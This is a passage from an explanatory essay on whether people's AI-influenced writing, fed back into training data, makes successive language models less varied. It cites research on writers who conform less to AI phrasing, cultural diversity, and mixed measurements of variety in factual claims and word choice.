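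People who avoid phrases that sound like AI could have a disproportionate influence on the next model. In Thejaswi and colleagues' theory, writers who conform least contribute most to the retrained model's style, because their text contains more of their own preferences. If half of all writers conform at 0.9 and half at 0.5, the second half's preferences count five times as much. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) provides some evidence that writers differ in this way. It analyzes over 50,000 documents from the chat platform Discord and from research papers, and finds that people's writing since ChatGPT varies widely in how closely it resembles AI text.

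Liu reports a broader historical argument from Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento. He argues that globalization has reduced some kinds of variety, such as the number of languages, yet small new cultures keep appearing. Their appearance is a good reason to doubt that culture will become uniform, but it doesn't show that nothing will be lost. New online slang doesn't replace a dead language, for example. A small culture also affects the next model only if enough of its text reaches the training data.

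### Are newer models narrower?

If users' changed words and views already had a strong effect on the next model, each new model should be less varied than the last, but the measured trend is mixed. Wright and colleagues found growing variety in factual claims in most model families, even though model collapse should remove rare claims first. Parikh found growing agreement on single words.

Neither trend isolates the effect of users. Larger models and better training could add rare facts faster than a feedback loop through users removes them, so a weak loop could exist even though claims are growing more varied. Models can also pick up favourite words directly from one another, so their growing agreement on single words doesn't prove that users are involved.
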